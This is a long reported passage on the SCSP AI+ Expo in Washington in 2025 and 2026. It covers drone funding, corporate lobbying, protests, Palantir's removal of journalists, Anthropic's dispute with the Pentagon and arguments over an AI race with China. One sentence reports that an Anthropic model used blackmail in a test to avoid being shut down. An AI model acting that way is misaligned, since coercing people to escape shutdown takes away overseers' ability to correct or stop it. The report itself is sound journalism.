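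He also wanted drone swarms to protect American assets, and said many of the companies eager to build them were exhibiting at the expo. "I want a small amount of the government's money to go into that industry", he said. He told the audience to see the drone cage on the show floor, where young pilots were beating adults.

The weak point is the network, which Schmidt said would "presumably" be impossible to jam. George, on the same programme, expected a "cat-and-mouse game" between drones and defences against them, and the war in Ukraine has gone that way so far. The design would also suit Ukraine or Poland better than the United States, which is unlikely to face an invasion by land. Schmidt's description, at least as Goldman quoted it, did not include a person deciding whether to drop the bomb.

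Goldman's article does not mention that Schmidt had his own money in the drone industry, for which he was seeking public money. Forbes reported in January 2024 that he had founded White Stork, a start-up developing AI-guided attack drones. In July 2025, Ukraine's government announced an agreement on drone production with Swift Beat, a company he led. His stake does not make him wrong about drones, and he may well have invested because he believed what he said.

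### What the exhibitors wanted

Tesla showed its self-driving technology shortly before it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, while Elon Musk was pressing lawmakers over the rules for autonomous vehicles. Goldman called such demonstrations "soft lobbying". A congressional aide who has enjoyed one may be easier to persuade later.

OpenAI already had a government customer and came to publicise the installation of o3, then its leading reasoning model, on a secure government supercomputer at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI staff had carried the model there by hand on encrypted hard drives, a spokesperson told Goldman. The company presented the work as a service to American science. The installation was also a useful reference for other agencies deciding whether to trust OpenAI with secret information.

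Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, gave a keynote and advertised his state's data centers. He told Goldman that he wanted to talk to the leaders who decide where companies invest.

Rhombus Power had a larger role than any of these. Poulson's *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions* called it the expo's primary sponsor, although SCSP's May announcement had led with Palantir. On the last morning, the company promoted Ambient, a product for information operations against China, in a conversation with Gilberto Teodoro, the defense secretary of the Philippines. Teodoro was also a potential customer, because the Philippines was in a long dispute with China over the South China Sea.

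Later that day Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told another audience that the United States had unilaterally disarmed in information operations. Poulson objected that the military had a contract worth up to $500 million for such operations. Montgomery accepted that the contract existed but doubted that "there is $5 million worth of product out there". "We can spend money on things and produce nothing with ease", he said.

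In *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, Goldman (2025) reports spending several days at the expo and an industry gala without hearing anything about copyright, or about the Anthropic model that had used blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down. On the Tuesday of the expo, the same day as Schmidt's appeal for government money, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a report accusing AI companies of relying on subsidies and on steady military and prison contracts to make their business less risky.

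### Code Pink and No Tech for Apartheid

Members of the anti-war group Code Pink interrupted Gallagher on Monday morning and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice later that day. Medea Benjamin, a co-founder of the group, blamed Rice's "lies" for hundreds of thousands of deaths in Iraq. On Tuesday three protesters held up two Palestinian flags during Schmidt's session and shouted "You are killing people in Palestine, shame on you" before guards forced them out. Some protesters had registered more than once to get back in. Poulson counted at least five disruptions by Wednesday afternoon.

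Code Pink also demonstrated at Google's booth with No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that wants Google and Amazon to give up Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. The protesters' slogan was "No tech for genocide". By late May the Palestinian health ministry had counted more than 54,000 deaths in Gaza.

The complaint about Nimbus applied only loosely to Schmidt, who had left the board of Google's parent company in 2019, two years before the contract. His expo had more direct links to Israel. SCSP had given space to the Israeli embassy and to MIND Israel, a think tank run by Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence. It had also scheduled a panel on the AI alliance between the American and Israeli militaries. When a protester interrupted the panel on Wednesday, guards quickly dragged him out. One panellist, the former White House cybersecurity official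 Anne Neuberger, told the audience that she was scared, as "a visible proud American Jew", because she had seen no security on her way in.

Olivia DiNucci, a Code Pink organiser, said the group also wanted to reach people who were new to the industry and looking for work, and to tell them that they need not give their lives to "death and destruction". SCSP and its exhibitors wanted to reach the same young people. The Red Cross, which had a booth again, took a quieter approach, with graffiti-style questions such as "Does AI make wars better or worse?"

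### The reporters

*The New York Times* had reported on Palantir's work with the Trump administration's data about Americans, and on Tuesday 3 June the company called the article "blatantly untrue". The same day, Caroline Haskins was at Palantir's booth for WIRED, taking notes, photographs and video of software demonstrations. She had written about the company's Gaia demonstration the year before.

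She stepped away, and when she came back Eliano Younes, Palantir's head of strategic engagement, told her that WIRED was not allowed in. He gave no reason and said he would call the police if she tried again. This is her account in WIRED. Techdirt's *Palantir Continues To Burnish Its Evil Tech Overlord Reputation* quotes it at length, and *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration* (Roush, 2025) summarises it.

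Later on Tuesday, guards acting for Palantir removed at least three more journalists, this time from the hall itself: Jessica Le Masurier of France 24, Max Blumenthal of The Grayzone, and Poulson. WIRED relied on Poulson for this part, so its account and his are not independent. According to Poulson's more detailed account, Younes refused Le Masurier's questions at a talk, and she later questioned Palantir's staff on camera about a $30 million addition to the company's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Poulson and Blumenthal filmed guards removing her, and Younes and two colleagues had the guards remove them too.

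WIRED reported that the journalists were able to return, but Poulson wrote that guards ejected Blumenthal for good about an hour after the two of them negotiated their way back in. Blumenthal had asked Yadlin about his part in loosening Israel's limits on killing Palestinian civilians, and an attendee had angrily confronted him over the word "genocide".

Accounts of the filming rule also differ. According to Poulson, SCSP insisted that any filming without explicit permission broke the terms of attendance, and he and Blumenthal promised to ask first. According to Techdirt, the guards wanted them to stop only when an attendee objected. The difference is large for a television reporter, because the stricter rule lets a company prevent a filmed interview from starting by withholding permission.

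Younes defended himself in a long post on X. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Palantir, summarized his defense as a complaint that the journalists' coverage was unflattering and that one of them had once been rude at a press conference. A company can reasonably decide who enters its booth, but removing reporters from a public hall is different, and SCSP made that decision, whoever asked for it.

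Poulson came back on Wednesday. SCSP staff kept him away from the stage where H.R. McMaster was speaking, and a guard searched his backpack before the last big panel. He asked whether the guard was looking for flags, and the guard laughed and said yes. Half an hour earlier, Poulson had stood about two feet from SCSP's chief operating officer, Michael Gable, in a food court queue and listened to him discuss how to tighten security for 2026.

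## The third expo, May 2026: a wider programme and the question of China

The third expo ran from Thursday 7 May to Saturday 9 May 2026, after a day of partner events on Wednesday. At 11:05 on Friday, visitors could choose between a keynote on drug discovery and one by Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. SCSP's agenda includes many such choices, and fairly little of it outside the Exchange concerns defense. The agenda shows only what was planned, but some speakers and hosts also published accounts of their sessions.

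### Finance, science and robot battles

Thursday's programme had panels on biotechnology, factories and robots. Keith Sonderling, the acting secretary of labor, and OpenAI's head of government sales each had a slot on the careers stage. On Friday the Copyright Alliance had an hour-long session on a subject that Goldman had missed in 2025. The bookstore scheduled a talk by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg on her book about Project Maven.

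Bajraktari promised drone races between American service members and AI pilots. On Saturday, families could build robots and have them fight, according to SCSP's *The AI+ Expo Opened to Everyone*, and teachers could attend workshops on AI in schools. ADST, a diplomatic history association, showed a bot that draws on past negotiations to advise on new ones.

In his published speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) said that "the race for technological leadership is not a spectator sport", but he said little else about the race. He called it a mistake to treat AI as a break in history that needs an entirely new set of rules, and compared AI to the telegraph and the ticker tape. He warned that nobody may be able to tell how an opaque model reached a decision, that an error could spread quickly if many firms use the same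 tool, and that criminals could do more damage with AI than without it. In response to these dangers, he said that firms remain responsible for what their tools do and that the SEC will not tell them which models to use.

That addresses the opaque model better than the shared error. A firm that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to check its own model, but many careful firms can still sell the same shares at the same time because they all bought the same software. Atkins proposed no specific measure against this. He spent more of the speech on cryptocurrency, including how securities law should treat "crypto vaults", programs that invest users' digital assets to earn them a return.

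The Energy Department promoted its Genesis Mission, which links AI systems, supercomputers, laboratories and large scientific datasets to speed up research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke at the expo, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), one of 17 federal laboratories in the project. Tom Grimes, a data scientist there, discussed lessons from more than 50 generative AI projects. In one, AI agents help oceanographers gather data, run an ocean model and plot the results.

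The 2026 expo had a wider programme than the 2025 one but was no bigger. PNNL estimated 400 speakers and 175 exhibitors, while SCSP had counted more than 500 speakers and 176 exhibitors the year before.

### The Exchange looks fifty years ahead

The United States turned 250 in 2026, and SCSP named that year's Exchange "America at 300: Force of the Future". The programme included sessions on the Army, the defense industry and American strategy at 300. Two former national security advisers, H.R. McMaster and Stephen Hadley, joined the strategy session with Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar best known for studying how rising and established powers end up at war.

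SCSP also listed Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary; Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator; and Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander who prepares the alliance's forces for future wars. A general from the Defense Innovation Unit had a fifteen-minute slot on "Drone Dominance". Eric Davis, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a twenty-minute slot on "Why Machines Fail at Teaming", one of the few titles on the programme to suggest the technology might fall short.

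The fifty-year theme was an odd match for SCSP's explanation of why the forum mattered. SCSP wrote that the future of warfare "is not coming in five or ten years" but had already arrived. It called the present "the dawn of automated wars", in which algorithms increasingly provide the advantage in information, decisions and killing.

### The companies, and Anthropic's fifteen minutes

Google, Exiger and Rhombus Power returned as sponsors. Exiger's software traces a company's suppliers, and their suppliers, to find where the company depends on a single source. The firm had a session on the central stage whose title called supply chains and AI "A New Domain of Warfare" in a struggle over which country dominates economically. Exiger gains if its customers see supply chains as a battlefield, but the worry also has a basis in fact, because China has restricted its exports of rare earths.

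SCSP's list of featured speakers includes neither Schmidt nor anyone from Palantir, the lead sponsor in 2024. SCSP was still adding names, so either could still have appeared.

Boston Dynamics showed its robot dog, Spot, in two slots on the demonstration stage, and Parallel Systems had one slot for its self-driving rail vehicles. Anthropic had fifteen minutes on Thursday at 12:35, just before the chip designer Nvidia, and OpenAI presented on Friday.

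Two months earlier, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in letters dated 3 March. It was the first American company to receive the label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). According to Mathews's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (2026), Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon refused. When Amodei would not give way, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

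By April, two courts had issued different preliminary rulings. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. At the May expo, its staff could therefore seek business at the Energy Department's booths but not at the Defense Department's.

The courts remained divided after the expo. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But the Pentagon had used a separate rule against the company, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that action by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic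 said it was considering a further appeal.

### China in the slogans and on the programme

SCSP's *Insights at the AI+ Expo* declared, "The race is on. America is built to finish first." Bajraktari went further in his invitation, writing that the technologies and alliances discussed over the four days would "determine whether the next century is defined by American values and ingenuity".

The session titles were more patriotic than hostile. Eight open-stage sessions in the published highlights have "America" or "American" in their titles, such as "Financing the Next American Century" and "Technology and the Golden Age of America". Only one event has China in its title, "The China Challenge: The View from Taiwan", which filled most of Wednesday. SCSP's *Invitation* promised discussions of chip supply, drones, batteries, and the use of AI to spread propaganda automatically and to detect foreign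 influence campaigns.

SCSP also listed a twenty-minute special address at the Exchange by Hsu Szu-Chien, the vice minister for policy at Taiwan's defense ministry. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Trump was due in Beijing on a state visit within days. A private host like SCSP can give a Taiwanese defense official a public platform with less diplomatic fuss than the Pentagon would cause.

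SCSP also gave days to three other places: India, Ukraine and Africa. The India forum was by invitation only, and the Ukraine day covered what the war there has taught about military innovation. The Africa AI Village concentrated on small, cheap systems that suit local needs and depend little on who has the most powerful model.

Speakers at the Hill and Valley Forum, another Washington meeting of technology executives and lawmakers, had been blunter about China on 24 March. China came up in nearly every session, according to *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026). Senator Rick Scott told the audience that Beijing wants "to destroy our way of life", and the investor Keith Rabois called the AI race "existential". Taiwan's vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim, asked in a recorded video for Taiwan to join Pax Silica, an American-led technology initiative (*VP Hsiao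 highlights Taiwan-U.S. AI collaboration*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

But the forum also exposed a conflict of interest. Politicians who believe in a race want companies to give up sales for it, and some companies that talk about the race don't want to. Nvidia had recently won approval from both the American and Chinese governments to sell advanced AI chips to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson urged executives "to keep American technology American", and Senator Jim Banks was sponsoring a bill to make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before exporting them.

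### How China builds AI

On Thursday afternoon, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a panel in a side room on what Americans misunderstand about Chinese AI. The panellists came from the American Enterprise Institute, Yale, the Jamestown Foundation and the consultancy Sinolytics. The institute's account of the panel, *How China Builds AI Power* (2026), mostly does not identify who said what.

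The panellists described a China where Beijing sets priorities and supplies money, while companies, provinces and laboratories compete with one another. Matthew Sheehan had made a similar point about Chinese companies in 2024. The competition produces duplicate projects and excess factories, but Beijing often tolerates this waste because it wants many experiments. The state can also wait years for a return on its money, which helps in hardware, where American investors are often less patient. The panel objected to two popular pictures of China, one of a single authoritarian state carrying out a master plan and the other of a wasteful imitator that depends on subsidies and stolen technology.

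The panellists also thought that China's main strength was using AI in factories, hospitals, banks and logistics, more than building the most advanced model. They expected its manufacturing to help it in robotics, a priority of its latest five-year plan. At the Hill and Valley Forum, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had similarly conceded that the Chinese were "a little bit more practical" about what to do with AI, though he insisted that "AI is an American birthright" and that they had it only by copying American models.

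The panel said that American export controls on chips had slowed China's access to the best hardware and helped preserve an American lead, but had also pushed Chinese companies to design their own chips and get more out of weaker ones. The Institute for Security and Technology added that, despite the controls, Chinese companies released several models close to the best in the world in the weeks before Trump's visit. The releases suggest that the controls delay China for only a limited time, although nobody can say how good Chinese models would have been without them.

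### Is there a race to win?

SCSP has a stronger argument for describing AI as a race than its slogans offer. In a report from its defense panel, SCSP (2022) argued that China had a plan for defeating American forces and that the United States should respond by building on military strengths that China could not quickly copy. The aim was technological superiority over every potential adversary, so that American forces could move more freely in the Indo-Pacific and the country could keep its commitments. The underlying argument is that this superiority would help deter a war over Taiwan, because Beijing is less likely to start one it expects to lose. If AI now determines which side sees, chooses and shoots first, the United States can't avoid the contest by declining to take part.

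Framing AI as a race also changes how people argue about limits. In March, Karp told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it. Because they will, he said, the Pentagon should have "wide license". This argument has some force for autonomous weapons, although a weapon that its own side cannot control is not much of a deterrent. It does not support surveillance of Americans, which would do nothing to deter China, and Karp himself supported limits on AI at home.

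Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University challenged the idea of an AI race more directly in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026. Lohn, who was not writing about the expo, argued that winning the race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. To benefit, he argued, a country must first develop the technology and put it to use. The AI must then give it a particular advantage over a competitor, and the country needs a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage leads to the result it wants despite the competitor's efforts to prevent it.

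Lohn examined eight types of advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and elsewhere. Better AI could be decisive, useful, negligible or harmful. He expected some decisive advantages but not many, because other bottlenecks remain, opponents adapt, and one country's lead in AI may be too small and brief. He also set out six theories of victory, including cooperation, where both sides gain; dominance, where the stronger side imposes its will; and denial, where one side stops the other from reaching its goals. In his view, the United States has relied mainly on dominance and has also pursued denial through export controls.

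This criticism applies less to SCSP's 2022 strategy, which specifies an opponent, a region and a purpose, and so contains at least the beginnings of a theory of victory. "America is built to finish first" specifies none of these, nor what the country would win. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate AI races with China. These include races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use, and America could lead in the first but lose the others.

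The main objection to this conclusion is Schmidt's 2025 argument that self-improving AI could turn a six-month lead into a permanent one, in which case a single race would decide the others. China's recent models so far support Lohn's doubts about small, brief leads, but they can't show what would happen once AI does most AI research.

Much of the 2026 programme fits poorly with the idea of a race with China. A drug that a company in Shanghai discovers with AI can still treat a patient in Ohio, and teachers in China lose nothing when an American teacher learns to use AI.

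### Protest and AI safety

The Institute for Security and Technology and the Pacific Northwest laboratory do not mention protests like those of 2025 in their accounts of the 2026 expo, but both were describing their own sessions and would have had little reason to.

The published highlights of the 2026 agenda include no session named for AI safety or for the loss of human control over AI. These are only highlights, though, and Anthropic could have discussed either subject in its untitled slot. The programme did include related subjects. EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, had an hour on Thursday, IBM ran a workshop on teaching responsible AI, and George Washington University said it planned a booth for its institute on trustworthy AI. SCSP's *AI+ Expo*, written afterwards, put "the responsible deployment of transformative technologies" last in a list of themes that began with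 innovation leadership.

Speakers on the China panel said the United States and China should coordinate on shared catastrophic risks, including AI that escapes human control, even while they compete. Trump's visit to Beijing a few days later produced only a preview of future talks about guardrails for the most advanced AI.

On the show floor, Court Corley, chief AI scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), presented ModCon, a part of the Genesis Mission that PNNL described as an effort to "build and deploy self-improving AI systems for scientific discovery".
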